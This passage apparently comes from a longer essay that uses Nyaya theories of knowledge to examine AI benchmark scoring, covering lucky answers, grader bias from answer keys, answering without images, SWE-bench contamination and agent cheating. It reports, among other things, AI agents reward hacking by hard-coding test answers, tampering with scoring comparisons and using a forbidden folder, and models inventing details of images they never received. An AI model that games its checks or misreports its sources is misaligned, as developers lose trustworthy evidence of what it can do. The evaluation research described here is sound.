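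The check can also miss much more serious errors. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, and their automatic checks flagged none of them. Each of the four language models that judged the same solutions caught at most about a third. In a separate study, the arithmetic check and a language model together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers. The answer is more likely to depend on a misstated rule than on a slip of arithmetic, so these checks are worst at finding the errors that matter most to an early Nyaya author.

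Outcome scoring also hides correct working in solutions with wrong final answers. Such solutions from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the expected intermediate values, and up to a quarter of a model's wrong solutions contained all of them. A solution like this may be good evidence of an ability even though its final answer is wrong.

### Marking the proof

Some newer tests give no credit for a right answer unless the argument is complete. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) used 382 competition problems with known answers and required a proof for each. A language model checked the final answer, then whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6-Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8.1%. These figures combine the two checks, so they don't show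 how many right answers were rejected because of their proofs.

The researchers tested the checker by comparing its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of a stronger model and resolving the disagreements by hand. The checker was right 93.5% of the time. Its 6.5% error rate is much higher than the proportion of lucky answers in the physics study, so a checker like this couldn't reliably measure a proportion that small.

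Completeness also depends on how much the model writes. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to be as brief as possible, accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 points, because the models skipped important steps or stated them without proof. A model might be able to fill a gap it leaves. Deducting marks for the gap is fair if the task was to write a proof, but the gap isn't evidence that the model reached the answer by luck.

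Contests that set only proofs have no separate answer to guess. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two contests that ask for final answers, and that leading models also do well on difficult proof contests. People reviewed the grades for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The proof results are better evidence of sound reasoning than a comparison of error rates from studies with different rules, and they suggest that the zero out of 13 from the International Mathematical Olympiad no longer describes the best models.

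Grading a proof still requires recognising which errors invalidate it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that used Hall's theorem, which states when every member of one group can be matched with a different member of another. The theorem is true, but the student had set up the two groups wrongly, so it didn't apply. One grading attempt gave the solution 0 for this reason. Another gave it 6 on the assumption that the student had silently corrected the mistake, which nothing in the solution supported.

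Graders make this mistake when they mark each part of a solution separately and add up the marks. The student earns some marks for using the theorem and more for drawing the right conclusion from it, even though both steps depend on a wrong set-up. Having the same model grade the solution several times doesn't help much, because its grades tend to cluster around the same wrong value. As in the mist case, the student applied a true rule to something that wasn't there, and a Nyaya debater would not give partial credit for knowing the rule.

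### Graders who can see the answer key

People who check a model's working often also give the grader the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps. They asked eight language models to grade the physics solutions by reporting whether there was an error and which step contained the first one. Each model graded once without the correct answer, and once with it and a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

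The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The graders' mean score rose from 0.637 without the key to 0.796 with it, which looks like a large improvement in checking the working.

Almost all of the gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which graders flagged 29.9 percentage points more often. They flagged solutions with right answers and flawed working 8.3 points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. This is no evidence that the key helped with these solutions, but with only 24 of them, it doesn't establish that the key did harm.

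A grader could do even better on this measure without reading any working, by flagging every solution whose answer differed from the key. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of (83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888. It would miss all 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, including the two lucky ones.

Pervasion explains why the key helps with one group and not the other. If a problem has a single right answer, a solution that gets it wrong must contain an error, so a wrong answer is a good reason to infer one. But an error doesn't always produce a wrong answer, just as fire doesn't always produce smoke. A right answer is therefore a deviating reason for thinking that the working is sound, as the 24 solutions show by reaching right answers despite errors in their working.

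A grader can recognize that a solution contains an error without finding where it is. With the key, the graders identified the first false step in 37.9% of the flawed solutions, up from 26.1% without it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar difference with proofs built from equations. The best models were very good at telling correct proofs from broken ones, but much worse at explaining step by step why a proof was correct.

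### What a false key does

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the graders false keys for 82 solutions with wrong answers. Each key listed the solution's wrong answer as correct, while the solution itself stayed the same. The proportion of solutions that the graders flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key.

The false key made graders overlook errors that they had already found. In 177 cases, a grader without a key had identified the exact step containing the error. The same grader passed the solution in only 2 of those cases when it had the true key, but in 98 when it had the false one. The false key also affected the stronger graders. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions when it had no key and 19.2% when it had the false one.

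The researchers also tried the reverse, giving graders 50 clean solutions with a wrong answer presented as the key. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 199 cases, a grader flagged a solution it had passed when given the true key. In 165 of these, the grader reported an error in a middle step that the researchers had labelled as correct, rather than just noting that the answer disagreed with the key.

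A grader can reasonably trust a key that it has been told is correct. In Nyaya terms, the key is testimony, and a grader with no reason to doubt it may accept that an answer that disagrees with it is wrong and infer that there is an error somewhere in the working. But neither the key nor that inference shows which step is false. Some of the original reference answers were also faulty, so graders will sometimes be given false keys even when no one has planted them.

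Sun and colleagues found that the final answer in a solution can have a similar effect even without an answer key. They took solutions with bad reasoning that four open models had wrongly judged valid, and added one to the final answer, changing 20 to 21, for example. The verdict changed to invalid in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. The reasoning was as bad as before, so the models reached these true verdicts only because the answer was now wrong.

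In another of their examples, 60 vehicles include twice as many cars as trucks, and a solution derives the correct answer of 20 trucks from an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had never written.

Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing graders without the answer key and reporting separately how well they grade correct answers with flawed working. Even without the key, a grader may solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one given, as the models that Sun and colleagues tested often did.

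## Guessed answers and images never seen

Sriharsa, who used the mist case against Udayana, also had an example that involves no reasoning, unlike a solution with an error in its working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* describes a bookie who holds five shells in his closed fist and asks a gambler how many there are. The gambler hasn't seen the shells, but on a hunch he judges that there are five and says so. Sriharsa denied that the gambler knows this, because the gambler hit on the truth by accident.

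The person who took mist for smoke had a bad reason, but the gambler has none, so there is no pseudo-reason to blame. The tenth-century philosophers Udayana and Bhasarvajna defined prama in a way that still seems to exclude his guess. On Sriharsa's reconstruction of their definition, a person knows that something is a cow only by being aware of a feature it really has, such as a dewlap, that distinguishes it from everything that isn't a cow. The gambler isn't aware of anything that distinguishes a fist holding five shells from one holding four.

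Sriharsa objected that these distinguishing features have nothing in common, so the definition is just a list. He also described two people who are each told that five fruits hang from a tree, one by a reliable speaker and the other by an unreliable one. Only the first knows this, but she need not be aware of any feature of the fruit that the second has missed.

### Whether a guess is a cognition of the right kind

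The opening list of topics in the *Nyaya-sutra* has separate entries for uncertainty, suppositional reasoning and final conclusion. An inquiry begins in uncertainty and ends in a conclusion, which is knowledge. Das notes that Jayanta likewise held that a pramana produces an apprehension free of doubt. If the gambler thinks "perhaps four, perhaps five" and says "Five" only because he has to say something, he hasn't concluded that there are five. His answer is true, but he has no settled cognition that a Nyaya author could call prama.

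In Sriharsa's version the gambler does make up his mind, so his true judgement is prama by Gangesa's definition. But his judgement is harder to explain than the one in the mist case, because Gangesa and Jayadeva found one virtue for lucky inferences and another for lucky testimony, and the gambler has neither inferred nor been told anything. Their followers would have to find a hidden inference (perhaps from the bookie's habit of holding five) or admit a prama that comes from none of the four sources.

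A multiple-choice test treats the doubtful gambler and the convinced one alike, since both mark the same option.

### Correcting the total

Suppose a system knows the answers to a share p of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

a = p + (1 − p)/k,

which rearranges to

p = (ka − 1)/(k − 1).

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, p is (2.8 − 1)/3, or 60%. On a test of 100 questions, the system knew 60 answers, guessed the other 40, and got 10 of those right.

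This formula corrects the total but doesn't identify the guesses. Ten of the 70 right answers were lucky, and nothing on the answer sheet shows which ones. An early Nyaya author who wanted to withhold credit from those ten couldn't do so with the formula.

Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use the same formula to simulate exams with five options per question. They say its main assumption is that people who don't know an answer guess blindly, without ruling out any options. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, critics have long objected to corrections of this kind because examinees often have partial knowledge.

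A second system might know only 40 answers but rule out two wrong options on each of the other 60 questions. It would get about half of those right and also score 70, and the formula would again give 60%. In the tank test, the system that picks the option with a unit can always rule out the other three, so it scores 100. The formula gives p = 100%, although the system never does the division.

Someone who has good reasons to reject three of the four options has inferred the answer, so ruling out options isn't always a shortcut. The formula doesn't account for whether the reasons are good.

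### Making wrong answers cost something

Under ordinary marking, a guess has some chance of earning a mark, while "I don't know" has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this encourages models to guess when they are unsure. It proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and an abstention gets 0.

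*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests the memory of models that handle images and text, uses a rule of this kind with a threshold of 80%, so a wrong answer loses 4 points. If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − 4(1 − q) = 5q − 4,

which is above zero only if q is above 0.8. The system that knows 60 answers and guesses 40 would expect 70 − (4 × 30) = −50 points. If it left those 40 blank, it would get 60.

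A milder and older rule deducts 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer, or a third of a point with four options. The same system's expected score is then 60 points whether or not it guesses. But if it can rule out two options, each guess still gains a third of a point on average.

Penalties help only if they change how test-takers answer. Pink and colleagues show that if examinees answer every question and the examiner adjusts the pass mark to suit the scoring rule, the same people pass with or without penalties. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring rules on 31 language models. The mild penalty ranked the models in nearly the same order as ordinary scoring, and the stronger GPT-5 models rarely abstained.

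Some tests also remove the options. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions, adding a point for each right answer and deducting one for each wrong answer. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, for a score of about −10 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain when it lacks a fact. The report gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately because a single index can hide the difference between a model that guesses and one that abstains too often to be useful.

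All of these rules discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong guesses, but a lucky guess still earns a full point. Gangesa could accept that, since no true answer loses credit. The rules also depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty, so they would not stop the gambler with a strong hunch from answering.

### Answering without the question

Removing the question shows more directly how much a score depends on the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on new items. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version where chance is 10%.

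A language model had written many of the extra options, and this seems to have made the wrong options easier to spot, even though adding options should have made guessing less successful. The correction for guessing gives p = (4.1 − 1)/9, or 34%, for a system that never saw the questions.

This shows that the options give answers away, but it doesn't show that models use them when they also have the question. To avoid the problem, Chandak and colleagues suggest withholding the options, having the model write its own answer, and using a second model to compare that answer with the correct one.

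Models can also do well from the answer options alone, without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options from three tests, and all twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on shallow cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number among the options. In one case the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle. Being the odd one out is a deviating reason, since it led the model to the correct answer in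 the first set and a wrong one in the second.

In other explanations, the model tried to work out what the question was and then answered it. On ARC, models that did this had reconstructed the question correctly in 83% of the cases where their answer was right and 9% of the cases where it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations as soft evidence of how the models chose, which seems right. If the explanations are accurate, many of these answers were inferences, and some used the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

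### Answering without the image

Many medical tests pair a question with an X-ray, a scan or a photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from questions published by two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They also chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20% on those questions.

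| Questions | GPT-5, with image / without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with / without | GPT-4o, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA (1,141) | 86.6% / 82.9% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 69.9% / 68.9% |
| NEJM (743) | 80.9% / 67.6% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 66.9% / 37.3% |
| NEJM, image needed (175) | 66.3% / 37.7% | 67.4% / 37.1% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored below chance on the 175 questions because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the sensible response, but GPT-4o ranks last under ordinary marking.

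To see what the other models were relying on, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, while its score with images rose to 90.9%. The original wrong options must have been helping it guess, perhaps because certain diagnoses tend to appear together in such questions. Some models may also have seen the published answers in training.

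In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. One model read out a Texas licence plate. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

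On six established tests, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

To find questions that don't need the image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question with this instruction than when the image was missing but the prompt didn't say so. The usual check therefore probably misses some questions that a model can answer without looking. In Nyaya terms, the model is like the doubtful gambler when it is told to guess and like the convinced gambler when it isn't.

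Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. This cut one microscopy test from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but it doesn't show that the model can't use images, because the filter keeps only questions on which the text led every model to a wrong answer, and a model that relies on the text will do especially badly on those. The filter also discards questions that a model could have answered from the image. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

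Swapping the image avoids this problem. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues kept the text and options but substituted an image that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it must have got both versions right at least 35% of the time. That is hard to explain unless it was using the images, though it used them less than its original score suggests.

### Perception needs an object

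On the Nyaya view, perception requires contact between a sense organ and an object, and the object supplies the content of the perception. AI systems have no sense organs in the ordinary sense, but receiving an image is a reasonable counterpart to contact. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake is still in contact with the rope. A model that describes an X-ray it never received has no such contact, so even an accurate description didn't come from perception.

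Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, the X-ray fails to upload, and a model reports that the X-ray shows pneumonia. The patient does have pneumonia, and the X-ray does show it. Since the model never received the X-ray, the natural alternative source is inference, with the patient as the site, the fever and cough as the reason, and pneumonia as the target. The reason is deviating because people with bronchitis can have both symptoms without pneumonia. If the model did reason this way, the early authors would reject the inference, and Gangesa would accept its true conclusion. But the report describes a shadow on the lung and never mentions the cough, so it gives little sign of this reasoning.

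A model that begins "Based on the image provided" when it received no image also makes a false claim about its source, even if its diagnosis is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Vatsyayana's view that people can identify how they know something, in thoughts such as "My knowledge is perceptual" or "My knowledge is inferential". The details the model invents need to be judged separately too. If its report puts the shadow in the left lung and the pneumonia is in the right, that detail is false.

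So the diagnosis can get credit as an inference, but not as a reading of the X-ray. The doctor ordered the X-ray to get evidence beyond the fever and cough. A diagnosis inferred from those symptoms adds no new evidence, and a doctor who thinks it came from the X-ray will count the same symptoms twice. For the same reason, correct answers given without images may support a claim that a model can diagnose from written notes, but not that it can read scans.

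Developers can train models to notice that an image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that stopped a model from answering questions about blank images, though it also made the model refuse some valid questions. The remaining failures mostly involved real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question, such as another patient's chest X-ray. In those cases the model has contact with an object, but not the one the question is about.

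## Answers recalled from training data

Some of the models that answered medical questions without the images may have been trained on the published answers, and may have recalled them rather than guessed or inferred them. Gangesa allows that someone who mistakes mist for smoke and infers fire can still reach a prama (true cognition) if there is a fire, but he doesn't count a memory as a prama, however accurate it is.

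### Why a true memory is not prama

Suppose a woman sees a pot in the morning and remembers it in the evening. Seeing the pot was a prama, and it left an impression in her. Annambhatta's textbook, which Sylvan quotes, defines recollection as a cognition that arises only from such an impression.

One reason to exclude memory from prama is that it reveals nothing new. Jayanta and Udayana attributed this argument to the Mimamsa school and rejected it. Someone who keeps looking at a pot has a series of perceptions, and all of them can be prama even if the later ones reveal nothing new. So "novelty", a common shorthand for the Nyaya condition, excludes too much, at least for these two authors. According to Matilal's *Memory*, some other Nyaya authors did require a new fact.

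Jayanta's own reason was that a memory is not produced by its object. The woman would remember the pot even if someone had since smashed it. This reason seems to exclude too much, because people also infer past rain from a swollen river, though the rain is over. Jayanta replied that the inference is about the river, which still exists. Similarly, he said that inferring that one's brother will arrive tomorrow is about the brother, who exists today.

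Udayana gave two arguments, which Matilal translates. The first concerns a pot that was dark before baking and is now red. If the woman's memory reproduces exactly what she saw, it presents the pot as dark, which is no longer true. She can correctly think that the pot *was* dark, but Udayana counts this as a new cognition that memory helped to produce, because nothing in her original perception placed the darkness in the past. As Matilal points out, the ordinary word "remember" covers both the exact reproduction and the new cognition, so this argument applies only to memory in a narrow sense.

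Udayana's second argument is that a memory's truth depends on the truth of the perception it came from. A man who mistakes a rope for a snake and runs away will later remember a snake. His memory matches what he perceived, but it is false because the perception was false. Matilal compares this to copies of a painting that may be a forgery, where checking that a copy is exact does not show whether the original is genuine.

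This seems the better argument because it also covers a pot that hasn't changed colour. But it raises a question about testimony, where the hearer also seems to borrow truth from someone else. Gangesa can answer this more easily than the early authors, since he doesn't require the speaker to know.

Jaina philosophers, by contrast, counted true memory as prama, and *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* names two Vaisesika writers who accepted memory as a source of knowledge.

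In ordinary English, people know many things they only remember. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* distinguishes remembering that one was born in a hospital from remembering the birth. Das notes that a state of knowing can rest purely on memory. Someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia knows it, but recalling it is not a prama.

Nyaya authors exclude memory only when the whole cognition comes from it, and not because they distrust it. Every inference from smoke to fire includes recalling that smoke always comes with fire. Similarly, a system asked how long a 240-litre tank takes to empty at 16 litres a minute infers the answer if it remembers how to divide and calculates 15 minutes, but only recollects it if it remembers "15 minutes" from an answer key.

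### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means that test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original programmer's repair, known as the gold patch, is public, and so is much of the discussion around it.

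OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found the leak. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

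GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, which involved the software Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting was added around Django 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the gold patch and 15 turns to draw out details, and a judge model checked that it had not given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given a task's ID, produced the repair, including the line numbers.

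OpenAI published examples but no count. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives one. Its researchers showed models a task's number and a few facts from the report, then judged how much else they could recall. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorised solutions, because the weaker signs include naming the right file, which a model can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but also up to 53% of the time on files outside it.

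### What the leak did to scores

The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's statement. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points came from recall.

The faulty tests make this conclusion more plausible. About 82 of the 138 reviewed tasks had faulty tests, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass those only with inside information, a perfect programmer without it would score at most 83.6%. Near that score, remembering an unstated function name may raise a model's result more than programming better would.

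*BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect by leaving out tasks it identified as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading submissions fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, enough to lower a score of 70% to about 62%. On tasks that should take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. On another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, the largest overall fall was 55.9%.

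*BenchChecker* suggests that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. That may be right, but the contaminated tasks could also have been easier than the others in the same time band. Leaving them out would then lower the score even if no model had remembered anything.

### What evaluators decided

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its search had found fewer and milder leaks and no model had produced a complete gold patch. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. By then, scores on the public part of the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

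Anthropic kept using SWE-bench Verified but changed the scoring. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening the tasks for signs of memorisation and leaving flagged tasks out of the headline scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Screening preserves some comparison with older results, but its usefulness depends on how accurately it detects memorisation, and it does not repair the faulty tests.

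### Three ways to tell recall from working out

The most direct test is to write fresh items of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Suppose a system remembers a share *r* of the old items, always gets those right, and solves a share *s* of any items it has to work out. Its scores on the old and fresh items are then

old = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*, and fresh = *s*,

which gives

*r* = (old − fresh)/(1 − fresh).

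A system that scores 80% on the old items and 60% on the fresh ones would have recalled the answers to half the old items. But recall added only 20 points to its score, because the system could have solved 60% of those items anyway.

The calculation fails if the fresh items are harder or easier than the old ones, and it is difficult to match their difficulty when the items are real software faults. Fresh items can also be so similar to old ones that remembering the old ones still helps. They also stop being fresh soon after someone publishes them.

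Another test changes the numbers or names in the old item. If the tank now holds 252 litres and drains at 14 litres a minute, it takes 18 minutes to empty. A system that still answers "15 minutes" has probably remembered the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a programming version of this test called MaxxBench, on which models did much worse after small changes to the requirements or starting code. The researchers repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro and concluded that leading models may be overfitting to particular benchmarks.

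Changing the numbers in a question can lower a model's score even if the model hadn't remembered the original answer. For example, changing 240 litres to 247 makes the division harder for anyone. The test can also miss a system that remembers the worked solution and puts the new numbers into it. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the system has learned a general rule or can only fill in this one template.

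A completion test gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its repair also covered a missing password, which the hint didn't mention but the gold patch handles. A good programmer might have thought of that without seeing the patch, so this example is weaker evidence of recall than the comment that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted.

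*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version of the test that is harder to pass by reasoning. It hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly written questions than on established benchmarks. They still succeeded on some of the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. Someone who sees 12, 15 and 18, for example, might guess 21. A completion test therefore needs fresh items for comparison, just as the 76% for file paths is hard to interpret without the 53%.

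A model may have seen an item in training even if it fails to complete it. OpenAI compares models that have seen the items to students who saw an exam beforehand and do better even if they haven't memorised the answers. A model may also remember what to change in a program and write the change in its own way. *SWE Atlas* compared successful solutions with the gold patches and found them too different to be word-for-word copies, but acknowledges that this does not rule out memorisation.

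Completing an item does not show that a model relied on memory when it solved the task, because the model might also have been able to work out the answer.

### When recall is the right way to answer

No one can work out by reasoning alone that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A test of factual knowledge, such as the 6,000 questions that Jackson and colleagues gave their models, measures what a model has retained from training. Recalling an answer on such a test is not a shortcut, because recall is the ability being tested.

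Contamination can still spoil such a test. The 6,000 questions represent a much larger body of facts, and a model trained on those questions may answer all of them correctly without knowing any more about anything else. Recall is still the proper way to reach those answers, but the score no longer measures how much else the model knows.

In a reasoning test, recall is a problem even for a single item. A patch recalled from training data repairs the program as well as a new one, so the model can keep its mark for the item. But the model would have produced the same patch even if it could not have worked out the repair, so the patch isn't evidence that it can repair a fault nobody has repaired before.

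Experienced programmers also remember past repairs, and knowing when Django gained a setting is useful knowledge about Django. If the benchmark claimed only to test familiarity with 12 well-known Python projects, much of this recall would be legitimate. But OpenAI wanted it to measure software development more generally, and for that a model needs to apply what it remembers to code it hasn't seen. Remembering how Django works can be part of that, much as remembering that smoke comes with fire is part of inferring fire from smoke.

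### Whether Nyaya and evaluators have the same reason

By Gangesa's definition, neither the recalled patch nor the recalled capital is prama. An evaluator discounts the patch as evidence of reasoning but gives full credit for the capital. Nyaya philosophers exclude memory because of how it arises, whatever the question, while the evaluator's decision depends on what the test is for. Their general reasons therefore differ even where their verdicts agree, as they do on the patch.

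The complaint that a model has seen a question before resembles the Mimamsa requirement that knowledge be new, but prior exposure alone does not worry an evaluator. A system that saw the tank problem in training and still divides 240 by 16 to answer it has shown that it can divide. Jayanta and Udayana similarly held that someone who keeps looking at the same pot still has true cognition of it.

Jayanta's point that memory is not produced by its object is more useful. An evaluator checks something close to this by changing the numbers in a question. If the answer stays at "15 minutes" when the tank's numbers change, the tank in the question did not produce it.

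Udayana's argument about borrowed truth is the closest match for recalled answers. A recalled patch works because the programmer who wrote it understood the fault, so its success is evidence of the programmer's ability. If the programmer had made a mistake, a model with a perfect memory would have repeated it.

The comparison is imperfect, because Udayana was writing about people who remember their own earlier cognitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common Indian view is that a memory's standing depends on the cognition that formed it. A model trained on a patch uses someone else's work, which is more like relying on testimony. It is also unclear whether training involves any cognition. If it doesn't, the model has no earlier cognition to recollect, and anyone who still credits it with a cognition when it answers must allow that a copied patch could be prama by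 Gangesa's definition. The evaluator would still discount the patch, because the model could have copied it without being able to repair the fault.

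## Agents that pass the check without doing the task

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and editing files, sometimes pass the tests without repairing the program, whereas a patch that a model recalls from its training data at least repairs it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that calculates how many minutes a tank takes to empty. The agent can see the three tests the program must pass.

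| Litres in the tank | Litres drained a minute | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 16 | 15 |
| 252 | 14 | 18 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |

The agent writes a program that stores these three answers and returns 0 for any other tank. The program passes every test. But it also returns 0 for a tank that holds 300 litres and drains at 20 litres a minute, which takes 15 minutes to empty.

Another agent finds a finished program in a folder that the developer told it not to open, and hands in a copy. That program does divide, so it gets the 300-litre tank right as well.

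Researchers call both of these reward hacking, because the agent gets a high score by exploiting the set-up instead of doing the task as intended. But they are very different in Nyaya terms. The program with the stored answers doesn't work, so a developer who believes it works because it passed the tests has a false cognition, which no Nyaya author would call prama. The dispute about luck concerns only true cognitions, so it could arise over the copied program but not over the stored answers.

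Even the copied program isn't a very good example of luck. It works because whoever wrote it knew how to calculate the time, so the agent is a little like a hearer who relies on a competent speaker. An agent can break the rules and still get its answer from a good source.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks, lets agents skip a verification step, a shortcut that is closer to luck. Suppose an agent reports that a total is correct without checking the figures as required, and the total happens to be correct. The early Nyaya philosophers would reject the agent's conclusion, and Gangesa would accept it if the agent had really concluded anything. Exploit rates in the benchmark ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, but these rates don't show how many of the shortcuts ended in a correct result.

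### How METR scores a run that includes cheating

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents do software and research tasks, describes both correct and incorrect outputs that passed the check in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one run, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The program returned the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, so the output was correct but the program hadn't calculated it. In another run, o3 interfered with the scoring system's comparison so that a meaningless output counted as a match.

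METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR leaves successful hacks out of the scores it reports, but warns that it may miss some. It tried two detection methods on runs by an older Claude model, and together they found five hacks. Looking for suspiciously high scores caught three, and having a language model read the transcripts caught four.

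How detected hacks were handled mattered much more for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

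| What METR does with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | Not published |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

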